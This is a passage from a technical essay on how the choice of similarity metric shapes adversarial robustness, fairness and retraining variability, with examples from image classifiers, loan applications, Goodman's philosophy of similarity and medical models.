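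An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the 90% at which Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robustness will level off, however much computing power goes into training.

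The figure of 727 is a rough estimate, because all three people were on the research team and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to recognise even without an attack. The attacks also targeted an unusually robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An attacker has to change the visible shapes in a picture to change the answer of a network that relies on them.

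### Listing the permitted changes

An analyst can avoid using a distance by listing the changes that should not matter and giving each a range. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write such a change as P(x, k), where x is the image and k is a setting such as JPEG quality. The neighbourhood of x is the set of images that P produces as k varies over its range.

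Liu and colleagues applied nine kinds of change, including JPEG compression, brightness, fog and several types of blur, to images given to six models from OpenAI and Meta. These models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as classification. They measured robustness by the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of an image. The embeddings often moved far apart. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

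This approach assumes that the analyst knows which changes will occur and how strong they can be before the content is lost. Rotation and shifting are not among the nine, so the results don't cover the shifted 1. The experiments also tested each kind of change alone, so they missed combinations such as fog in a heavily compressed picture. Most of them used only five evenly spaced settings for each range, so a failure between two settings would go unnoticed.

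Optimal transport treats brightness as a material that can be moved. The distance between two images is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, where work is the amount of brightness moved times how far it moves. Analysts usually rescale the images first so that both have the same total brightness.

For the digit 1, a shift by one pixel then has a distance of 1, because all the brightness moves by one pixel. Turning the 1 into a 7 moves a sixth of the brightness an average of about 11 pixels to form the bar, so the distance is just under 2. The shifted 1 is now nearer to the original than the 7 is, which agrees with what people see. But a shift by three pixels has a distance of 3, so the 7 is again nearer than a slightly shifted 1. Using optimal transport means assuming that small movements are harmless and large ones are not, regardless of how they change the content. The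 rescaling also makes a picture and a uniformly darker copy of it identical.

### Distances learned from people's choices

LPIPS and the newer DreamSim are based on experiments in which people see a reference image and two alternatives, and choose the alternative that is more similar to the reference. Developers then adjust a distance between network features until it predicts these choices.

What "similar" means depends on the questions people are asked. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets of people's similarity judgements. BAPPS, used for LPIPS, contains small patches of photographs with distortions such as blur. NIGHTS, used for DreamSim, contains whole synthetic images that differ in pose, perspective, colour or the number of objects.

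Learned distances depend on neural networks, so deliberate changes to an image can make them wrong. Croce and colleagues changed the reference image by at most 4/255 under L∞ to make a metric rank the wrong alternative as closer to it. They tried this on DreamSim and on metrics based on CLIP, an OpenAI design trained to match images with captions. The CLIP-based distance between two images is √(1 − s), where s is the cosine similarity of their embeddings (1 if they point in the same direction).

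They also made robust versions of CLIP by training it further on attacked images. The table gives results on NIGHTS, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Metric | Agrees with people | Agrees under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| Robust CLIP, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% |

An analyst who accepts every image within a small DreamSim distance of the original therefore relies on a measure that an attacker can control. Robust CLIP largely removes this weakness on NIGHTS, and its training also improved agreement with people on unaltered images. On BAPPS the best-fitted version in the table did much worse, agreeing with people in 74.7% of cases without an attack and 29.2% with one.

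Croce and colleagues also used the metrics to filter sexually explicit images by giving each new image the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. When attackers could change explicit images by up to 8/255, DreamSim's detection rate fell from 95.6% to 5.4%, and a robust CLIP model's fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. Fitting a metric to people's answers to one question can make it worse at another. Fitting the robust CLIP model to the choices in NIGHTS lowered the share of safe images it labelled as safe from 88.6% to 78.4%.

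The robust metrics still depend partly on norms. Their developers trained them with an L∞ neighbourhood and tested them with L∞ and L2 attacks, so a norm determines which changes the learned distance has to withstand.

### A distance that depends on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called projected displacement, which needs no trained network. The same change can be large for one image and small for another, depending on whether it leads towards a different class. For an image x and a change δ, the measure is

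d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (β‖x̃ − x‖₂)

where x̃ runs through reference images with a different label from x, u is the direction from x to x̃ with length 1, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves in that direction. With β = 1/2, a value of 1 means that the change goes halfway to some reference image.

Suppose that the only reference image is the 7 from the earlier example. Adding the bar turns the 1 into this 7 and gets the value 2. Shifting the 1 to the right gets 0, because it changes none of the bar's pixels, and shifting it to the left gets 0.25, because it changes one of them. A neighbourhood of radius 1 therefore contains both shifted digits and excludes the 7, which no L2 ball around the 1 can do.

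But the measure still compares pixels in fixed positions. If the bar of the reference 7 were one row lower, adding a bar in the top row would get the value 0, even though it would still turn the 1 into a 7. More reference images reduce this risk. Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 per class on ImageNet.

They first define an ideal version that uses the true boundary of each class instead of reference images. No change with an ideal value below 1 alters the correct label, so a perfect classifier is robust at that radius. But computing the ideal version requires the correct label of every possible image, which is the same difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues identified. The practical version depends on a selection of training images and on two numbers set by hand, 50 and 1/2. With β = 1, an image could move almost all the way to another class before its value reached 1.

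To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied each of 150 common distortions, such as noise, blur and fog at five strengths, to 5,000 images. They used the differences between pairs of images from different classes as examples of harmful changes. No L∞ threshold could exclude the harmful changes without also excluding many of the distortions. Projected displacement and DreamSim each had a threshold that separated most of the harmful changes from most of the distortions. But replacing a whole photograph with another is easy to detect, and the test included no small edits like those that turned one digit into another.

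Muthukumar and colleagues then attacked six published ImageNet classifiers with an L∞ radius of 16/255 and scaled back any change whose projected displacement was too large. The best classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32%, and the worst one's rose from 4% to 17%, which moved it up one place in the ranking. These gains may be too high, because the attack searched the L∞ ball and applied the new limit only afterwards. They acknowledge that an attack designed for the new neighbourhood would often find more failures.

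### Does the metric explain the vulnerability?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are easy to fool partly because people measure similarity in one way and the data favour another. They call a pattern f(x) useful if it correlates with the correct label y, which is either −1 or 1:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The pattern is robustly useful if some correlation remains when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input:

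E[min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A pattern can meet the first condition and fail the second. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using such a pattern, because it helps predict the label. Which patterns fail the second condition depends on the set of permitted changes, which people choose.

An example with two features illustrates the mismatch. The features average 1 and 0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in both classes. The two features are equally informative. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ and is right 92% of the time, while the sign of x₁ alone is right 84% of the time. At the centre of a class, the L2 distance to the decision boundary is 0.2 for the more accurate classifier and 1 for the other. If we instead measure each feature in units of its standard deviation, the distances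 are 1.41 and 1, so the more accurate classifier is also more robust.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a general result for two classes with normally distributed features. They let an attacker increase the classifier's loss while paying a penalty C for the L2 size of the change. For d independent features with variances s₁, ..., s_d, their formula for the extra loss becomes

(Cs₁/(Cs₁ − 1))² + ... + (Cs_d/(Cs_d − 1))² − d

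With C = 4, two variances of 1 give an extra loss of 1.56, while variances of 1.5 and 0.5 give 3.44. For a fixed total variance, the loss is smallest when all features vary equally, which is when L2 and the distance suited to the data agree up to scale.

In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To people, the training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still labelled 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harder version, they gave all images of each class the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on normal images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal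 photographs and help to classify them.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that it is unsurprising if networks use predictive patterns that are fragile "under a human-selected notion of similarity". In their view, robust training mainly imposes a human preference about which patterns to use.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied by constructing attacks that exploit flaws in one network. A new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist and claim only that fragile patterns are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples.

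Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that the mix of the two causes depends on the radius. They tested whether an attack on one network also changed the output of four others that differed only in their random seed. At small radii, a sizeable share of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the other networks. At larger radii, most attacks affected all of them, as one would expect if the attacks used patterns in the data. They also repeated another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on images stripped of fragile patterns was supposed to produce a robust network. Under attack at a radius of 8/255, the resulting network was only 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for one trained on attacked images.

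Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the networks themselves. They estimate that the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, against roughly 10 to 20 for natural photographs of the class. A region that large passes close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the human figure counts only natural photographs, while people would also recognise a cat under faint noise, which can change every pixel. Even so, the networks confidently label some images of noise "cat", which is an error under any metric that reflects human judgement, so a better metric alone would not fix these networks.

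### What fixed norms are good for

Norms have practical advantages that the alternatives partly lack. An L∞ radius of 8/255 fully describes a neighbourhood, so anyone can check whether an image lies inside it, and verifiers such as Reluplex can handle it. Neighbourhoods under DreamSim are hard to search because their shapes are irregular, and they change whenever its developers update the network.

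A shared norm also lets researchers check each other's results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses fixed settings. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists them as 8/255 under L∞ or 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under L∞ for ImageNet. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced the set of attacks that the leaderboard uses and tested published defences with it at their stated norms and radii. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, and another's from 68.7% to 36.5%. These overstatements would have been much harder to find if each team had defined similarity in its own way.

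The results on robust CLIP also suggest that L∞ is less arbitrary than it looks. Training against small L∞ changes brought the model's measure of similarity closer to people's judgments. Croce and colleagues suggest this may be because the training suppressed patterns without visible meaning.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the norm and having people remove test images that an attack can make invalid. Removing the 727 images they identified raises their network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. The list would need updating, however, since a stronger attack or a different network could produce new invalid images.

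## A loan application: units, categories and whether similarity is a fact

Every value in a photograph measures brightness, so a norm at least adds up quantities of the same kind. A loan application mixes euros, years and categories such as the purpose of the loan. Before a norm can compare two applicants, someone has to decide how many euros count as much as one year of age.

Suppose Anna earns 30,000 euros a year and is 40 years old. Ben earns 30,500 euros and is also 40, while Carla earns 30,000 euros and is 60. Whether Ben or Carla is nearer to Anna depends on the unit used to measure income.

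| Distance from Anna | Income in euros | Income in thousands of euros |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 500 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 20 | 20 |

These distances are the same under L1, L2 and L∞ because Ben and Carla each differ from Anna in a single feature. One year of age counts as much as one euro when income is in euros, and as much as 1,000 euros when income is in thousands. Ben and Carla are equally far from Anna when one year counts as much as 25 euros, and which of them is closer changes at that point.

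The unit also determines which applicants a robustness test compares with Anna. If income is measured in euros, the L∞ neighbourhood of radius 20 around her contains people aged 20 to 60 who earn almost exactly what she does. If it is measured in thousands of euros, the neighbourhood of radius 0.5 contains people of almost exactly her age whose incomes are within 500 euros of hers. A model that marks applicants down for their age could fail the first test and pass the second.

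### Letting the sample set the scale

Standardising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The units cancel, so euros and thousands of euros give the same result, but distances now depend on who else applied. If the standard deviations are 15,000 euros for income and 12 years for age, Ben is 0.03 from Anna and Carla is 1.67 from her. If the same three people applied to a loan scheme for staff in a single pay grade, the standard deviations might be 200 euros and 15 years, which would put Ben 2.5 from Anna and Carla only 1.33 from her.

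One unusual applicant can greatly change distances measured in standard deviations. Adding a person with an income of three million euros to 1,000 applicants with an average income of 30,000 and a standard deviation of 15,000 raises the standard deviation to about 95,000. An income gap of 15,000 euros then shrinks from 1 standard deviation to 0.16.

The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of features that vary together. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair, the distance is

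d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

If age and income are standardised and have a correlation of 0.5, someone one standard deviation above Anna in both is at a distance of 1.15 from her. Someone one standard deviation older who earns one standard deviation less is at a distance of 2. The formula gives a larger distance for the rarer combination, whether or not that combination matters for repaying a loan.

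### Categories and impossible applicants

Categories have no units to cancel. They can be numbered, but the distances between them then depend on the order. If four loan purposes are numbered alphabetically in English, as business, car, education and furniture, then business is three steps from furniture. In German the order is "Ausbildung" (education), "Auto" (car), "Geschäft" (business) and "Möbel" (furniture), so business is only one step from furniture. Alternatively, each category can have its own yes/no feature. Any two categories are then 1 apart under L∞ and √2 apart under L2, so the category can never change within an L∞ radius below 1.

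A common distance for mixed data divides each numerical difference by the feature's range and adds 1 for every categorical feature that differs. With incomes from 0 to 100,000 euros and ages from 18 to 78, Ben is 0.005 from Anna and Carla is 0.33 from her. Becoming self-employed would move Anna a distance of 1, the same as earning 100,000 euros more. An analyst who finds this absurd can give categories a smaller weight, but has to decide how small.

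*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* requires identical categories in its robustness condition, which avoids this choice. It also divides numerical features into steps and states the tolerance as a whole number. With steps of 10,000 euros, incomes of 30,100 and 39,900 would fall into the same step, while 29,900 and 30,100 would fall into different ones.

Which features should be held fixed depends on the question. Anna cannot change her age to get a loan, so a study of what applicants can do to influence a decision should hold age fixed. A study of data errors should vary it, because a clerk can mistype it. A study that compares different people also has to let age vary.

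Other changes produce records that no real applicant could have. If a 20-year-old has worked for four years, an L∞ neighbourhood with a radius of three years includes a 17-year-old who has worked for seven. Derived features can also become inconsistent. Someone with debts of 6,000 euros and an income of 30,000 has a debt ratio of 0.2, and changing only the ratio makes the record contradict itself. A verifier that searches such a neighbourhood may report a failure that no genuine applicant could cause. Excluding impossible records is safe only if the lender's software also rejects them, because typing errors can create them.

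### A radius taken from a model's weakness

After fixing a metric, the analyst still has to choose a radius. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) write that, to the best of their knowledge, researchers have chosen perturbation sizes "arbitrarily for each dataset". This is a remark about earlier work on decision trees, not a survey finding. They propose an algorithm that picks the size automatically.

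The algorithm first trains a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, without any defence against attacks. An exact solver then looks for L∞ changes that make the forest misclassify test records. The algorithm adjusts the radius ε until the success rate

η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at ε) / (ordinary accuracy)

is about 10%. For a forest with an accuracy of 80%, this is the radius at which attacks reduce the accuracy to 72%.

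The table shows the average radius for four datasets. The other columns show how ordinary random forests performed at that radius in a later experiment, for which Gerlach and colleagues tuned them separately.

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 73% | 70% |
| Adult (census records) | 0.0033 | 85% | 84% |
| Malware prediction | 0.007 | 58% | 41% |
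| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 77% | 10% |

The method is reproducible, and it gives every training method on a dataset the same target. But the radius depends on how fragile one forest is. On three of the four plotted datasets, deeper trees led to a smaller radius, so a more fragile forest produces an easier test. The target also did not hold for the separately tuned forests, which lost about 1% of their accuracy on the census records and 87% on the fraud data.

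A lender also cannot tell from the radius which applicants are similar. If a feature such as age spans 60 years and is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.06 is about 3.6 years and a radius of 0.0033 is about ten weeks. If ages are in whole years, the smaller radius allows no change in age. Gerlach and colleagues also assign numbers to categories. They acknowledge that this distorts the distances between categories, but say that features with more than three categories are rare.

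### Goodman: similar in what respect?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that there is no right measure of similarity to find until someone specifies a respect and a purpose. If he is right, the difficulties above don't just mean that nobody has yet found the right metric for loan applicants. In the French version of his early-1970s essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), he compares similarity to motion. A claim that two things are similar is incomplete without a respect in which they are similar, just as a claim that something moves is incomplete without a frame of reference.

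However, he thinks similarity has a problem that motion does not. Adding a frame of reference completes a statement about motion, but stating the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant. "Anna and Ben are similar in being 40" means only that both are 40.

Goodman considers three ways to define similarity without specifying the respect in which things are similar. Requiring at least one shared property makes everything similar to everything, while requiring all properties to be shared makes no two things similar. The third way is to count shared properties, but he argues that any two things share as many properties as any other two.

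Counting only important properties would help, but importance varies with the person and the occasion. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport compares suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. In another, two glasses of colourless liquid look more like each other than like a third, which is bright red. One of the colourless liquids is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group the red liquid with the water.

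The same problem arises with a single numerical feature. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the C an octave higher or the D next to it. The D is closer in frequency, but a musician may well choose the other C. Similarity between incomes is ambiguous in the same way. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 euros adds as much as going from 100,000 to 110,000, but the first is a 100% increase and the second is 10%.

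### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved the claim about counting in 1969 and named it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling and a young swan are as similar as two ducklings are. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the proof in terms of predicates, conditions that a thing either satisfies or does not. Predicates that necessarily apply to the same things count as one.

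With only three possible applicants, a predicate amounts to a yes or no for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates.

| Predicate | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| earns over a million | no | no | no |
| is 40 and earns 30,000 | yes | no | no |
| is 40 and earns 30,500 | no | yes | no |
| is 60 | no | no | yes |
| is 40 | yes | yes | no |
| earns 30,000 | yes | no | yes |
| is 60 or earns 30,500 | no | yes | yes |
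| is under 70 | yes | yes | yes |

Anna and Ben share exactly two predicates, "is 40" and "is under 70". Anna and Carla share "earns 30,000" and "is under 70", and Ben and Carla share "is 60 or earns 30,500" and "is under 70". With n things, a predicate shared by two of them must be true of both but can be true or false of each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

If a model received these eight answers as features, any two applicants would differ in exactly four of them. Their L0 distance would be 4, so no radius could include one neighbour of Anna without including the other. A dataset with fewer columns gives unequal distances only because someone chose the columns.

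In a later paper, *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe groups the ugly duckling with Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour word for things that are green if examined before some date and blue otherwise. He proves a general theorem that covers both.

### Do some predicates count for more?

Blumson argues that it is hard to exclude artificial conditions, such as "is 60 or earns 30,500", and count only genuine properties. Removing predicates that nothing satisfies leaves every pair with the same two shared predicates. Keeping only the most specific predicates, such as "is 40 and earns 30,000", leaves every pair with no shared predicates.

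The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a middle position, which rejects properties formed with "or" but accepts those formed with "and", provided that something has both parts. Suppose that "is 40" and "earns 30,000" are both genuine properties. Anna has both, so "is 40 and earns 30,000" is also genuine. But "is 40" is logically equivalent to "is 40, or is 40 and earns 30,000", so Armstrong's rule excludes it as an "or" combination of two genuine properties. The rule avoids this contradiction only if each thing has a single property, and then two different things again share none.

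Blumson instead keeps all the predicates and gives them different weights. In his proposal, an "and" combination weighs at least as much as its parts, and an "or" combination at most as much. This reduces the influence of artificial conditions such as "is 60 or earns 30,500". However, it doesn't determine whether "is 40" should weigh more than "earns 30,000", and whether Ben or Carla is more like Anna depends on that. Blumson leaves open whether the weights reflect human interests, as Goodman thought, or the nature of things.

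Facts about measurement can settle part of this. Suppose an audit of payslips finds that recorded incomes have a random error with a standard deviation of 250 euros, and that recorded ages are never wrong by more than a year. A neighbourhood for data errors should then allow changes of up to several hundred euros in income and one year in age, and should exclude Carla, whatever unit the lender uses. The analyst still has to decide how rare an error must be before the test can ignore it. If the income errors follow a normal distribution, covering 95% of them requires a radius of 490 euros, and 99.9% about 820.

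A purpose can also favour some metrics over others. Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, compared distances by how well they predict a label from the nearest known cases. In a constructed problem with eight irrelevant features, predictions using the Euclidean distance, which weights all features equally, were correct 58% of the time. Predictions using a distance with learned weights for each feature were correct 90% of the time.

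On thirteen public datasets, however, Touza found no significant overall difference between eight methods, including the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances and several learned ones. Several metrics are therefore often about equally good, even when the purpose is clear. Predicting labels is also a different purpose from robustness testing. A distance that places people with the same label close together can place two records of the same person far apart if a small error in one record moves it across the boundary between labels.

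Goodman's argument therefore still allows some metrics to be better than others. Once a lender has said whether the test concerns errors in the recorded data or the prediction of defaults, evidence can show that a metric is wrong for that purpose, but not which purpose to choose. Goodman himself accepts that judgements of similarity work well enough in everyday settings, where the context makes the purpose clear.

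### Similar people, similar treatment

In lending, the purpose may be moral. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) propose that a system is fair if it treats similar people similarly, with similarity defined by a metric made for the task. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this idea, now known as individual fairness, with Aristotle's view of justice as consistency.

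Their system M assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of approval. If V is the set of people, d the distance between two people and D a distance between two sets of probabilities, the condition is

for every x and y in V: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

With two outcomes, one choice of D is simply the difference in the chance of approval. If Ben is 0.02 from Anna and she has a 70% chance, his must be between 68% and 72%. If the metric treats age as irrelevant, Carla is at a distance of 0 from Anna and must have exactly the same chance as her. (A metric in the strict sense never puts two different people at distance 0, but Dwork and colleagues do not require this.)

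This condition is a form of global robustness over inputs because it applies to every pair of people. Its tolerance grows with distance rather than being fixed for a single radius, so for any ε, the results of two people within ε of each other differ by at most ε. The condition compares different people under one model, not one person's results under two separately trained models.

By the chain argument from the one-feature classifier, a system that only answers yes or no must approve everyone or no one if steps shorter than 1 connect all applicants. If the system instead gives each applicant a probability of approval, that probability can rise gradually, but two nearly identical applicants may still get different answers by chance, which the rejected one might not consider fair.

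The distance between outcomes is also a choice. If one applicant has a 1% risk of rejection and another has a 2% risk, the difference in probability is only 0.01. Dwork and colleagues also consider a distance based on the logarithm of the largest ratio between probabilities, which puts these two applicants ln 2, or 0.69, apart. The difference in probability suits someone who cares about the number of additional rejections, while the logarithmic distance suits someone who objects that one applicant's risk is twice the other's.

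The lender can pursue its own aims within these limits. In Dwork and colleagues' method, it assigns a loss to each outcome and uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the fair system with the lowest average loss. If two people are 0.3 apart and the lender wants to accept one and reject the other, it can give them acceptance chances of 100% and 70%, or 30% and 0%. Giving everyone the same chance is always fair in this sense but rarely useful.

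Fairness and robustness differ in the shape of the neighbourhood. *FairQuant* (2024) explains that a verifier for ordinary robustness cannot check fairness by using a very large radius, because a neighbourhood that covers all applicants would require the same decision for everyone. A fairness test needs a neighbourhood that is wide in protected attributes such as sex and narrow in the rest. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) still treats both as cases of a single property relating inputs to outputs. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local from global individual fairness, as verification researchers do for robustness.

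### Who supplies the metric

Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the similarity metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one. They do not trust the lender to define it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Ideally, the metric would reflect who is truly similar for the task, but in practice they expect it to be "society's current best approximation". They point out that lenders and universities already use metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results, often without publishing them.

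A fair system can still do harm if the metric places a minority far from everyone else. In one of their examples, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and credit scores divide people into two distant groups. The low-score group contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of other people. A hostile lender could show this whole group an offensive advertisement and still satisfy the fairness condition. The advertisement would drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else.

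Dwork and colleagues discuss changing the metric when unequal opportunities have held down a group's scores. A regulator could treat the group's strongest members as similar to the strongest members of the majority, even though their scores differ. The researchers compare this with the practice at some colleges of adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants. Their mathematics works with any metric, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether such an adjustment is right.

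Writing down a complete metric is difficult even for people who agree on the aim. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) raises the question of how far apart two job applicants are if both have a year of experience but one has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's. Asking experts about every pair is impractical, since 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could supply distances within a group, while comparisons between groups may need human judgement.

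*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) shows how to approximate a metric by asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions, and how to extend it to new people. The method assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases and knows the field well, so someone still has to choose such an arbiter. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) only requires experts to say which pairs of people are equally deserving, because its authors doubt that anyone can state how similar two people are. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) instead uses people's judgements about predictions of reoffending, and suggests that existing judgements of individual cases may be easier to obtain than new comparisons between people. The resulting metric depends on what the researchers ask, as with the perceptual distances for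 photographs.

Other methods avoid learning the whole metric. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes earlier approaches that rely on an oracle, a judge who recognises unfair treatment without stating a distance. The method in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) needs only a small random sample of distances, even if the full metric is impossible to learn. But it guarantees similar treatment only for similar subpopulations, not for every pair of individuals, so Anna could still have a complaint even if her group as a whole does not.

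Averaging the answers of more people reduces random error, but it does not resolve a disagreement about principle. Suppose that half of the judges consider age irrelevant and put Anna and Carla at a distance of 0, while the other half put them at 0.4. The average of 0.2 would let the lender give Carla a chance of approval 20 percentage points below Anna's. Half of the judges would consider that gap discriminatory, while the other half would allow one twice as large.

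## A medical model trained again: changing the seed or the data

A lender or a hospital usually relies on a single trained model, but training it again in the same way can produce a different one. In medicine, two such models may give the same patient different diagnoses.

Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as the initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the training examples. The seed fixes these choices, so training on the same data with a different seed produces a different network.

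The two networks can be equally accurate and still differ, because accuracy depends only on the number of errors. Suppose two networks sort 100 patients into sick and healthy, and each is wrong about 10 of them. They agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same 10, but disagree on 20 patients if their errors don't overlap. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out that whenever a model makes errors, other models can make theirs on different people.

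### When the data do not settle the model

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. At first, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of infections grows at a daily rate of

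β − 1/D

This rate is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs therefore fit early case counts equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infectious with the first pair and only 4.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

Underspecification can give networks trained with different seeds different faults, whereas a fault in the training data can give them all the same one. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles before photographing them, ink helps to predict cancer in those photographs, and a network trained with any seed is likely to rely on it.

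D'Amour and colleagues trained a model several times, usually changing only the seed, and checked that all versions scored about the same on an ordinary test set. They then applied stress tests, which measure behaviour that matters in use but the ordinary test does not check. A wide spread in the stress-test results suggests that the training data did not determine this behaviour.

### A new camera and other stress tests

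Their main medical case was a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The photographs came from the United States and from eye hospitals in India. The researchers further trained an ImageNet-trained network on these photographs ten times, each time with a different seed. The stress test used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

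They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it. The AUC varied more between the ten networks on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Some extra variation was likely by chance alone, since the new camera had only 287 images and the ordinary test set had 3,712. A statistical test that accounted for this still found a difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). For two of the networks, the relation between score and actual frequency of disease was also nearly the same on all four familiar cameras, but not on the new one.

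The evidence from a second medical case is weaker. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than in overall accuracy. To test whether small group sizes explained this, D'Amour and colleagues randomly shuffled the skin-type labels across the images and measured the spread again. Only type IV, with 798 images, showed more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). For the other three types tested, p was between 0.29 and 0.54. With four independent tests, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower occurs by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory.

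The largest differences appeared with ordinary photographs. The table gives the average accuracy on ImageNet and several stress tests, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets. It covers 50 versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 30 versions of BiT, a larger one first trained on 300 million images. The BiT versions differ only in the final stage of training.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
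|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test, but only about twice as much on images with unusual settings. Accuracy on the ordinary test was also a poor guide to accuracy on pixelated and similarly corrupted images, so a developer could not have used it to pick the most robust network.

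In another case, researchers used the hospital records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 networks, with five seeds for each of three designs. They then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between networks, although the predictions should hardly have changed if the networks relied only on the patients' physiology. In two networks that differed only in their seed, the altered records mostly changed decisions about different patients or times.

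In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. A developer could therefore remove the dependence on time of day without losing accuracy on that test, but would first have to know that it was unwanted.

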